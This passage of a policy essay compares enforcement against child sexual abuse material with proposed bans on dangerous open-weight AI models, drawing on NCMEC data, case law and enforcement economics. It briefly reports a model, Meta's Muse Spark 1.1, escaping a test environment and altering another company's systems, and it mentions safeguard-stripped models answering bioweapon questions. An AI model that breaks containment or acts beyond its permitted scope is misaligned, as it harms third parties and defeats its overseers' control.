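# How policing child sexual abuse material differs from policing AI model weights

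## The comparison and the argument it supports

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images, videos and other files that depict the sexual abuse of children. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does, and developers store them in one or more files. Governments prohibit making, sharing or keeping CSAM, but many AI developers legally publish weights for anyone to download. Some published models may prove dangerous, which raises the question of whether the law could suppress weights as it suppresses CSAM.

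In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the US government should test highly capable AI models before release and ban those that fail, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. He opposes a general ban on open models, which he calls "a terrible idea". His critics reply that nobody could enforce even the narrower ban. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments ban guns anyway, and forbid much else that some people go on doing, "from copyright infringement to child porn", so imperfect enforcement is no reason to leave dangerous open-weight models legal.

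He is answering an objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who writes the newsletter Recode China AI. Peng wrote that once a developer publishes weights, people share them around the world in minutes, and that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad could still download the files.

Both sides of the debate accept Peng's point about speed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favours tighter rules on release but concedes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Graham Webster, a China specialist, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing weights after release would achieve nothing practical, because copies would remain online. Peng's complaint about who bears the burden has support from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, even though he thinks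 that powerful open-weight models carry serious risks. In a post covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he dismissed a US ban on Chinese models "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Besides listing other bans, MacCarthy argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the central site for sharing models, or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. For servers and customers abroad, he proposes cooperation with other governments, particularly China. He again draws on the CSAM comparison, saying that the US and China already cooperate against "global child pornography networks".

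The phrase "would have to" is too strong, because MacCarthy's own description of open weights includes the freedom to run them on one's own machines. Someone who has already downloaded a copy can do so without Hugging Face or a rented server.

### The terms

US federal law, which still uses the older term "child pornography", defines it as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets any of three conditions: a real person under eighteen took part in making it; it is a digital or computer-generated image that an ordinary viewer would take to show an actual minor; or someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. Stored data counts as a depiction if a computer can convert it into an image. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* describes such images as contraband that the First Amendment does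 not protect. A first offender faces fifteen to thirty years in prison for producing them and five to twenty for transporting them across state or national borders.

Weights are the product of long and expensive training. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking its developer, and can change its behaviour by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, alter and run on their own hardware. People often loosely call these models "open source", though many developers withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild them from scratch. The developer of a closed model keeps control of its weights. Customers send the model requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse them.

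A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, and anyone willing to alter it can remove its built-in refusals. MacCarthy cites a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

A host is a company that stores or serves files for others, such as a cloud provider, a social platform or a model-sharing site. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a host can check uploads against a list of hashes of known illegal images. Changing one digit of a file changes its ordinary hash, but a perceptual hash is based on how an image looks and still matches a slightly altered copy. Model weights have ordinary hashes too, but retraining a model changes its hash,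 and there are many retrained versions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had put more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

The legal definition of CSAM depends largely on what a file shows, so a trained person can usually identify it by looking, but nobody can tell that model weights are dangerous by looking at the file. Under MacCarthy's plan, prohibited weights (those that a law forbids people to publish, supply or possess) would be the weights of models that had failed a safety assessment, so what counted as an offence would depend on how good the tests were. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, warned that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some of these judgements may be wrong.

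The comparison is about whether similar enforcement methods would work against both child sexual abuse material and model weights, and it does not imply that the two are equally wrong. An abuse image is usually the record of a crime against a child, and people who share it add to the harm. Model weights are not a record of such a crime, and publishing them may harm nobody.

### Four acts a law can forbid

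"Banning" a file can mean forbidding people to make, publish, host or possess it. CSAM law forbids a wide range of acts. The Council of Europe's *Offences concerning child pornography* lists those that Article 20 of the Lanzarote Convention, a European treaty on the protection of children, requires each member state to treat as crimes: producing, offering, distributing, procuring and possessing the material, and knowingly gaining access to it online. The article doesn't list hosting separately. It covers only intentional conduct, so a company that deliberately makes the material available commits an offence, but one that unknowingly stores a stranger's upload does not. Legislators who want hosts to search for or remove such files have to write further rules.

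Making weights means training a model or altering an existing one. A developer who publishes weights cannot reverse the decision. Hosting can be restricted separately. The Week's *AI* quotes an Axios report that in 2025 US officials considered an executive order under which American firms could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. A ban on possession would apply to an engineer or hobbyist with a copy on a private drive. MacCarthy does not say whether his ban would cover such people.

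Much of his quarrel with Peng depends on which of these acts the law forbids, and when. A file that nobody has published cannot spread in minutes. If an American developer had to submit a model for review and the model failed, a ban on publishing would stop the weights before Peng's objection could apply. Foreign developers are the harder case. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. For eleven days, a government with authority over Moonshot could have examined a finished model and kept its weights off the internet. China's government had that authority. Washington could act only on American hosts and users, and after 27 July it would have been acting on a file already in circulation. (Whether Kimi K3 would have failed a review is another matter.)

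### The argument in premises

MacCarthy does not set his reasoning out step by step. Read as an argument about enforcement, it runs as follows:

1. Bans on CSAM reduce its circulation, though they do not end it.
2. Weights, like CSAM, are digital files that pass through hosts.
3. The conditions that make enforcement against CSAM work also hold for weights.
4. So a ban on dangerous weights would reduce their circulation in the same way.

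On a more modest reading, MacCarthy claims only that imperfect enforcement does not by itself defeat the case for a ban. The CSAM example is enough to prove this, since hardly anyone would legalise abuse images just because some people still trade them. The modest claim answers bad objections such as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", a line used by supporters of open weights that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. It does not show that a ban would do any good. But MacCarthy also predicts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards or illicit drugs. That prediction is about results, so it depends on all four steps.

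Premise 1 is a factual claim, though MacCarthy gives no figures for it. Premise 2 is true but limited. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which MacCarthy never states.

MacCarthy's own list of bans includes pirated films, which show the gap in the argument. They are digital files, they pass through hosts, and copying them is illegal. If a legal ban and a digital format were enough, the law would suppress pirated films about as well as it suppresses CSAM, and few people would claim that it does. Other conditions must explain the difference, such as how many people want the files and how willingly companies help to remove them. Guns support the argument even less, because seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, whereas the owner of a seized file may have left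 copies in a dozen places. CSAM is the closest of MacCarthy's examples to weights because it combines a digital format with a severe and widely supported ban, so the argument depends on it most.

MacCarthy does defend parts of premise 3. He argues that American law can reach the main hosts, and that the United States and China can cooperate where their common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". Successful enforcement requires both, and both could hold for weights, but he assumes the other conditions without arguing for them.

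The phrase "in the same way" in the conclusion raises a further difficulty. MacCarthy and Peng largely agree that a ban would stop ordinary companies and law-abiding users, but MacCarthy counts this as success and Peng as failure. For CSAM, MacCarthy is right, because every person who stays away from the images spares the victim some harm. For weights, the answer depends on which danger the ban is meant to prevent. MacCarthy worries partly about accidents, and cites a case in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Such accidents can happen to careful firms, so keeping those firms away from a badly behaved model does reduce the risk. If the danger is a deliberate biological attack, Peng's complaint still largely holds, because legitimate businesses were never the likely attackers.

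### What the unstated premise assumes

Premise 3 could be wrong in several ways, and five differences between CSAM and model weights bear on it. The most serious may be the harm that one missed copy can do. A host that removes some abuse images has done some good even if the rest survive, but a person who wants to misuse a dangerous model needs only one copy and can make more.

CSAM and open weights also differ in how far people agree that they are wrong. Almost nobody defends CSAM, whereas open weights have powerful advocates. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration backs open-weight models even while it accuses Moonshot of copying an American one. Under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code", the Atlantic Council has published an argument against barring Chinese open models.

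Model weights may be easier to police because the files can be much larger. A photograph fits on any phone, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A file that large is harder to store and move, and perhaps harder to hide.

Model weights have far more lawful uses than abuse images do. A host that deletes an abuse image deprives hardly anyone of a legitimate tool, but the weights that a criminal might misuse can also run ordinary business software. In an industry letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) pointed to factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms as places where AI should spread. A mistaken ban, or a correct one that also catches harmless versions of a model, would harm such users in ways that have little counterpart in the policing of CSAM.

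Demand also differs, since the market for CSAM consists of offenders, while companies build products on open weights and some governments promote them as national policy. Luong says China has gone "all in" on open-source AI, although Webster, in Tech Policy Press, found that its government places equal emphasis on security and control and has not decided how to balance them with openness. If Beijing favored openness, prohibited weights could stay publicly available on Chinese servers, and China would be unwilling to provide the cooperation MacCarthy relies on to close the gap in American jurisdiction.

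## How child sexual abuse material is policed, and with what results

MacCarthy gives no figures to support his premise that bans on CSAM reduce its circulation, but the agencies and companies that enforce the bans publish many. In the United States, enforcement usually starts when a company finds a file on its service and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a national reporting system called the CyberTipline. Following one image through that system shows who does what and where most reports stop.

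### How a company recognises a known image

Suppose a social platform reported an abuse image to NCMEC, and someone now uploads a copy to a different service, where nobody on staff has seen it. The second service's software can recognise the copy only if somebody has already examined the reported image and put its hash on a list that the service uses.

NCMEC keeps a list of this kind. Its analysts label the files that companies send in by type of content and the child's apparent age. They had labelled more than 77 million files by the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Analysts check an image or video at least three times before its hash is added to the list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had volunteered to use them.

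Online services routinely resize and compress uploaded pictures, so catching the copies requires a perceptual hash. One simple method shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid, discards the colour, and writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every darker one, producing a 64-digit code. Compression leaves nearly all the bright squares bright and the dark ones dark, so a copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, whereas two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about half. The software counts the differing digits and flags a match when the count falls below a chosen limit. Large companies use more elaborate measurements but compare them in much the same way.

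A looser limit catches more heavily altered copies, but it also flags more innocent pictures that have a similar pattern of light and dark. Even a very low error rate matters on a big platform. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a million, a service that checked a billion uploads would get about a thousand false matches. If those uploads also included a thousand real copies, about half of all the matches would be wrong. A person therefore has to look at the file before anyone accuses the uploader.

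Even a correct match only identifies the file. The uploader might be abusing a child, collecting images, or passing on a notorious picture out of outrage. Matching against a list of known images also cannot detect new ones, so the company has to learn of a newly taken photograph in some other way, such as through a user's complaint.

### What the law requires of the company

If an employee opens the file and confirms the match, the company must report it under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent child pornography offence to report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" and supply its own contact details. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. If an offence only seems to be planned or imminent, the provider may report it but does not have to.

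The section lists details that would help an investigator, such as the uploader's internet address, the time of the upload and the image itself, but the provider has "sole discretion" over whether to include any of them. After reporting, the provider must preserve the contents of the report for a year. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximums rise to $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

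Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or the content of their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. A company that never checks its uploads and receives no complaints has no actual knowledge of offences, and so has nothing to report. The hash matching that catches the image in this example is voluntary, and there is fierce dispute over whether governments should make companies scan private messages.

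*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report, gives a legal reason for leaving the search to companies. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, their searches could become warrantless government searches, and courts generally throw out evidence from those. NCMEC was therefore reluctant even to put advice on good reporting in writing. For the same reason, if a law ordered companies to scan, prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence the scans found.

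### Where the report goes

NCMEC tries to work out where the uploader is, and perhaps who the child is, and then makes the report available to the police. Most reports go to police abroad because American companies have users around the world. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads by people outside the United States and 9% concerned uploads by people inside it. NCMEC could not determine the uploader's location in the other 14%. It sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories, some through Interpol.

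NCMEC also sorts reports by how much the police can do with them. It calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company supplied too little, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. Together these exceed the number of reports it received that year, so neither figure can be used to calculate an exact share of the total. It escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

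In 2021 another federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company viewed it first. Some companies send reports automatically when a hash matches, because they lack reviewers or want to spare their staff from seeing the material. Others view the file but fail to record that they did. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that in both cases NCMEC could not open the file to assess it, and the police might have to apply for a warrant before they knew whether the report was worth pursuing.

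### What the report counts measure

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. They contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. These totals do not measure how much CSAM exists or how well the system is working.

The number of reports depends on who looks for the material. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only a little over 300 sent any in 2025, and five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the total. A service that reports nothing may have no CSAM or may never have checked for it. The public sent about 170,000 reports, less than 1% of the total.

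Repeated copies also inflate the totals. Only about half of the reported images and 28% of the reported videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over twenty years. Every copy matters to that child, but counting copies overstates the number of children abused.

Changes in the law alone can also affect the number of reports. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 federal law that made such reports compulsory.

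The figures for generative AI (systems that produce images, text or video on request) show how far one company can distort a total. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports with some link to the technology rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, after detecting suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing that the police could act on. The categories that NCMEC lists for the remainder add up to about 330,000. Counting only those, reports grew about fivefold in a year, which is still alarming but far less than the twenty-twofold growth in the total.

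Of the remaining reports, about 145,000 concerned people who had used AI tools on an existing CSAM file without typing a prompt, and 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt. Another 133,000 were too vague for NCMEC to determine how AI was involved. Only about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.

More reports could mean more abuse, more searching, or more duplicates, so a bigger total does not show that the system is doing better. The number of reports and the number of files can also move in opposite directions. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* gives the totals for 2024 as 20.5 million reports and nearly 63 million files, so in 2025 reports rose by about 4% while files fell by about 2%. Judging results requires looking at what the police do with the reports.

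### From report to arrest

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied this stage for the Stanford Internet Observatory in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They interviewed 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society and spent three days at NCMEC. Police officers had more reports than they could handle, but the researchers concluded that the main problem was that officers could not tell which to open first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single image, with nothing in the paperwork to show that one would lead nowhere and the other would expose someone who was abusing a child at the time.

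The companies were partly to blame. Many left fields blank in their reports, and staff turnover meant that new people kept having to learn the job. Companies also failed to tick the box that marks a file as a meme, so officers spent time closing cases about pictures that thousands of people had shared. Providers had to preserve evidence for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time an officer followed up a promising report.

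Congress has since dealt with that last problem. The REPORT Act became law on 7 May 2024, two weeks after the study came out, too soon for the study to have prompted it. According to amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year, the length the researchers had said they would prefer. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to the present levels. In December 2025 Congress required NCMEC to pass on all the supplemental data in a report.

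The quality of the reports has been slower to improve. In 2025 more than 10% of industry reports still lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had taken place. NCMEC named twelve companies, including Zoom, Grindr and Elon Musk's X.AI, where more than half of reports had this problem. It says that Grindr, X.AI and Amazon AI Services sent noticeably better reports in the first months of 2026. Providers decide what to include in a report, so naming companies publicly is one of the few ways NCMEC can put pressure on them.

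Reports that NCMEC traces to an American state go mainly to the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, which bring together local, state and federal investigators. The Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP), part of the Justice Department, funds them. OJJDP's *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program* gives the task forces' results for fiscal year 2024, and Schreiber-Beck (2025), in a document on the North Dakota legislature's website, reproduces those for 2023. The table also includes figures that ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, published for its investigations branch, and Indiana results from 95.3 MNC's *ISP grows ICAC Task Force to over 500 officers to protect kids* (2026).

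| Investigators | Period | Investigations | Arrests | Children identified or rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAC task forces (Schreiber-Beck) | Fiscal 2023 | about 184,700 | more than 10,800 | no figure |
| ICAC task forces (OJJDP) | Fiscal 2024 | about 203,467 | more than 12,600 | no figure |
| Homeland Security Investigations (ICE) | Fiscal 2024 | 6,939 | 4,959 | 1,783 |
| Indiana task force (95.3 MNC) | 2025 | 3,164 | 499 | more than 120 |

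The task forces made one arrest for every sixteen investigations in 2024, while the federal agents made more than two for every three. The agencies probably define an investigation differently. The rows also can't be added together, because Indiana's task force belongs to the national network and a single case may involve both local and federal officers. The table does show that American investigators arrest thousands of people for these offences every year. The task forces' arrests grew by about 17% between 2023 and 2024, although federal funding fell from $40.8 million to $39.9 million.

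Indiana received 29,635 tips in 2025, opened about one investigation for every nine tips, and made about one arrest for every sixty. These ratios are rough, because some arrests follow from the previous year's tips and some investigations begin without a tip. Many reports are duplicates or describe people whom nobody can identify, so a low ratio does not prove failure.

Sometimes, though, the bottleneck is a shortage of investigators. The Idaho Attorney General has written that when he took office in January 2023, the state's unit had a backlog of more than 1,400 tips and had made only 13 arrests in 2022. He had some interest in making this record look bad, since it was his predecessor's. A better hash list would have done little to help Idaho, because tips were already arriving faster than the unit could read them.

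Besides this routine work, the FBI runs nationwide sweeps. The Justice Department lists three that ended in May, August and December 2025. Together they led to 732 arrests and the rescue of 453 children.

### Operations across borders

Companies' reports contain little about sites whose owners want the material there. The police have to infiltrate those sites, trace payments or seize servers, usually in several countries at once. The largest recent case concerned Kidflix, a video platform on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides where a site is and who visits it. According to the Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others operation Stream on online child sexual exploitation*, 1.8 million users logged on between April 2022 and March 2025. German and Dutch authorities seized the server, which held about 72,000 videos, on 11 March 2025.

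Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported the Kidflix investigation, which involved more than 35 countries. By the time of Europol's announcement, which CDE Almería, part of a Spanish university, republished as *Global crackdown on Kidflix, a major child sexual exploitation platform*, police had identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 and seized over 3,000 devices. Some of those arrested had abused children themselves. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the operation had protected 39 children.

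These figures are small relative to the number of users. Police identified about one suspect for every 1,300 users and arrested one for every 23,000. The true proportions may be somewhat higher, because one person can hold several accounts and the investigation was still going on when Europol announced the results. But even if each offender had ten accounts, more than 99% of offenders would have remained unidentified. The operation did close a site that had run for three years, and it gave police evidence against people they might never otherwise have found.

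In Operation Alice, in March 2026, authorities from 23 countries shut down more than 373,000 dark-web addresses, as The Brussels Times reported in *Global crackdown shutters 373,000 dark web sites linked to criminal network*. One man in China had run all of them as a fraud, charging customers up to €215 for abuse material he never delivered. Closing the sites may therefore have removed very little CSAM from circulation, although they did display previews of it. The operation was more useful for generating leads on people who had tried to buy the material. Police identified 440 of about 10,000 customers, or more than 4%.

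That is a far better rate than in the Kidflix case, perhaps because every customer had paid in Bitcoin and supplied an email address. Tracing payments has become a promising way to investigate. Norwegian police developed a method for tracing cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, and police in seven countries used it in 2026 to find people buying access to dark-web forums. The Brussels Times' *Crypto tracing exposes child exploitation, with 28 arrested across seven nations* (2026) reports that police also identified two sellers and safeguarded three children.

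Other international work focuses on identifying victims. Twice a year Europol gathers specialists to study seized images for clues to where the abuse took place. In September 2026 experts from 28 countries spent twelve days together and identified 18 previously unknown children, according to The Brussels Times' *European police identify 18 child victims of sexual abuse* (2026). They also located 147 victims and identified five offenders. Experts at these sessions have identified 1,260 victims since 2014. That number is very small compared with the millions of files in the CyberTipline, but each identification gives the police a chance to stop that child's abuse.

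### Containment without elimination

This effort removes material from mainstream hosts. Companies find some files themselves, and in 2025 NCMEC also sent them more than 172,000 notices asking them to review or remove images, videos or text. Images and videos came down after 2.6 days on average. Some companies declined to act, and NCMEC names them. The effort also leads the police to thousands of offenders a year and to children who are still in danger. Those results would justify much of the work even if the number of images in circulation never fell.

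Policing has not eliminated the material, including images that NCMEC has known about for years. Pictures of one child turned up 1.4 million times. Detection worked each time, because a company or a member of the public noticed the copy and reported it. But after twenty years copies still appear, because people keep the files on their own devices and upload them again. Sites such as Kidflix also supply people who are willing to look for them, and when police seize a server, they do not reach the copies that its users have already saved.

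MacCarthy's first premise therefore holds for the hosts that cooperate. It probably also holds for circulation as a whole, since many of the copies that companies removed would otherwise have stayed where anyone could find them. But nobody can confirm this with a count, because nobody knows how many copies exist on private devices and hidden sites, or how many there would be without the bans.

The deterrent effect is even less certain. Long prison sentences and the difficulty of finding hidden sites probably deter some people, but arrest figures cannot be used to estimate how many. Arrests would rise if offending became more common, but also if the police got better at catching offenders. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar places or periods in which enforcement differed, using a measure of offending that did not depend on how hard the police were looking.

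The Kidflix investigation offers some evidence on whether contact with the police stops offenders, but it is hard to interpret. Europol said that most of the suspects were already in police records, which suggests that earlier contact had not stopped them. However, known offenders may be over-represented among the suspects, because people are easier to identify when their details are already on file. The suspects also would not include anyone whom an earlier arrest had frightened into stopping.

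## Enforcement intensity and the cost of a missed copy

The ban on CSAM is worth enforcing even though many copies survive. Critics of a ban on dangerous model weights often argue that a single surviving copy would make the ban pointless. The two positions are consistent if a missed copy of a dangerous model can do far more damage than a missed copy of an image. Testing this explanation requires a way to describe how strict a ban is and an account of how harm falls as copies are removed.

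### Five settings and a stopping point

Enforcement intensity is how hard the authorities press a ban. It has five settings, which a government can adjust separately.

| Setting | Light enforcement | Heavy enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who the authorities watch | Nobody, until someone complains | Every host or machine that could hold the file |
| Who is liable | People who knowingly publish the file | Also people who keep a copy, and hosts that fail to look for it |
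| Severity of penalty | A removal order or a fine | A long prison sentence |
| Tolerated error | Officials act only on confirmed matches | Officials block anything similar and correct mistakes later |
| Reach abroad | Domestic hosts and users | Joint police operations and pressure on foreign governments |

American policing of CSAM is near the severe end of the range on liability, penalties and reach abroad. It is more restrained in accepting errors and in requiring monitoring, since companies don't have to search for the material. A ban on AI model weights that took the same approach would punish people for keeping a prohibited model but would not require companies to check their servers for one.

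Economists have a standard way of deciding how far to turn such settings up. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and his answer was usually more than none. He added up three costs:

total loss = net damage from offences + cost of catching and convicting offenders + cost of punishing them

Net damage is the harm to other people minus whatever the offender gains. Few people would count an abuser's gratification as a gain, and leaving it out strengthens the case for enforcement. Fines cost society almost nothing because they transfer money from one person to another, while prison costs society more than the prisoner loses because it also requires guards and buildings. Becker wrote that a government concerned only with deterrence could cut offences almost at will by catching nearly every offender and punishing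 them harshly. But the extra police, courts and prisons would eventually cost more than the harm they prevented, and enforcement should stop rising at that point. Fleury (2019) calls the result an "optimal amount of crime" in the encyclopedia entry *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

Becker also asked whether a government could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more. It could if offenders cared only about the average punishment they faced. But the studies he cited of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the number of offences usually depended more on the chance of conviction than on the severity of the sentence. This is a reason to doubt that long sentences can make up for a low chance of arrest. Long sentences would probably deter someone who wanted to use a model for a mass killing even less, since that person already risks the most severe penalties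 available.

### Why removing some abuse images does some good

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) is the leading American case on how the harm from abuse images divides among the people who view them. The victim, known in court as Amy, was eight and nine when her uncle abused her to produce the images. After therapy, she was "back to normal", according to her therapist's notes. At seventeen she learned that people were trading the images online, which set back her recovery badly.

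Doyle Paroline admitted possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed Amy. She did not know who he was. She asked the court to make him pay nearly $3.4 million for all her lost income and future treatment. The trial judge awarded nothing, because the government could not show that she would have lost any less if Paroline had never had the pictures. An appeals court then held that every possessor was liable for the full amount.

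The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both answers and told judges to set a sum that reflected the defendant's "relative role in the causal process" behind the losses. They could consider how many other offenders there were, how many of the victim's images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed any. Someone who distributes an image may cause thousands of further viewings, so stopping a distributor does more good than stopping a viewer.

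The Supreme Court majority in *Paroline* wrote that Amy's trauma would "probably be less if only 10 rather than thousands" had seen the images. In this sense, the harm grows with each copy or viewing, so removing a tenth of the copies removes roughly a tenth of the harm. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that Amy's injury was indivisible and that nobody could know Paroline's share of it. He cited an estimate from her lawyers that put the share at one part in 71,000, or $47. *The Supreme Court's Approach to Restitution For Victims of Child Pornography Possession* (2014), a legal commentary in Verdict, also called the harm "arguably indivisible".

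Roberts had a point about individual victims. If Amy was hurt most by knowing that strangers everywhere had the pictures, cutting their number from 70,000 to 63,000 may have reduced her distress by much less than a tenth. But the harm adds up across victims. If a host and the police remove every copy of a little-known set of pictures, they end that child's exposure, even though other people still trade Amy's.

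Finding an abuse image can also lead the police to a child who needs rescue, whereas finding a copy of model weights might at most lead them to someone who is planning an attack. The file alone would not reveal the plan, because other people use the same file for ordinary work. Nearly all the benefit of finding a copy comes from taking it away from someone who might misuse it.

### When one copy is enough

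Threshold harm is harm that a single holder can cause in full, so the surviving copies matter more than the number removed. If a model could guide a competent group through a biological attack, one group with one copy would be enough, and removing the file from nineteen other groups would not make that attack any smaller.

Economists draw a similar distinction about public goods, benefits that everyone shares whoever provides them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared three ways in which people's efforts can combine. In the first, the efforts add up. Under a "weakest link" rule, the smallest effort sets the result, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether a town floods. Under a "best shot" rule, which Hirshleifer had described in 1983, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories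 look for a cure and one finds it. Harm can combine in the same ways. The harm from the trade in abuse images roughly adds up across participants, while a catastrophic attack follows the best shot rule, because the most capable and determined holder of the weights determines how bad the outcome is.

The weakest-link rule applies to governments trying to prevent such an attack. If nineteen countries remove a file and one leaves it online, everyone can still get it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found in their experiments that people left the effort to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicted. This is mildly encouraging for governments that all want a ban, since each would know that its own neglect could make the ban fail. But it gives no reason to expect help from a government that would rather keep the file available.

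A simple formula shows how much difference threshold harm makes. Suppose that *k* holders have the weights. A ban takes access away from each of them with probability *p*, and each holder who keeps access causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. Any given holder then causes a catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and avoids causing one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*. Multiplying that last figure by itself *k* times gives the chance that all the holders avoid it, and the rest is the risk of at least one catastrophe:

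risk = 1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)ᵏ

| Holders (*k*) | Chance that a holder with access causes a catastrophe (*q*) | Risk with no ban | Risk if *p* = 0.9 | Risk if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 88% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

If twenty groups would each be certain to succeed with the file, a ban that stops each of them 90% of the time still leaves an 88% risk that at least one succeeds. On average, two groups keep access. If each group has only a 1% chance of success with the file, the same ban cuts the risk from 18% to 2%, almost in proportion to the copies removed, much as with abuse images. But with a thousand such groups, the ban leaves a 63% risk, and even a ban that stops 99% of them leaves nearly 10%.

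The effect of a ban depends on *k* times *q*, the expected number of catastrophes without enforcement. When this number is well below one, a ban reduces the risk roughly in proportion to the share of holders it removes. When it is well above one, the ban has to remove most of the holders before the risk falls much. For a given value of *k* times *q*, the risk is nearly the same whether a few people are quite dangerous or many people are very slightly so. A million downloaders who each have a one in five million chance of causing a catastrophe produce the same 18% risk as twenty who each have a one in a hundred chance.

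So the objection that one leak makes a ban useless is right only if many of the people who hold the weights are both able and likely to misuse the model. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for existing models, but causing a catastrophe usually requires more than the weights. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. These requirements keep *q* down however many people have the weights.

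Threshold harm also undermines Becker's stopping rule when *k* times *q* is high. Becker assumed that each additional offence does more harm than the last, so preventing an offence is worth most when offending is common, and enforcement brings diminishing returns. With twenty groups that are certain to succeed, the returns increase instead. Raising *p* from zero to 50% lowers the risk by about one part in a million, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the risk by 70 percentage points. A government that asked only whether the next small step was worth its cost would never start, even if a very strict ban would have been worthwhile. It should compare the total cost of a strict ban with the total cost of having none. A moderate ban could be the worst choice, because it would cost a good deal and barely reduce the risk.

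### Where the formula is too simple

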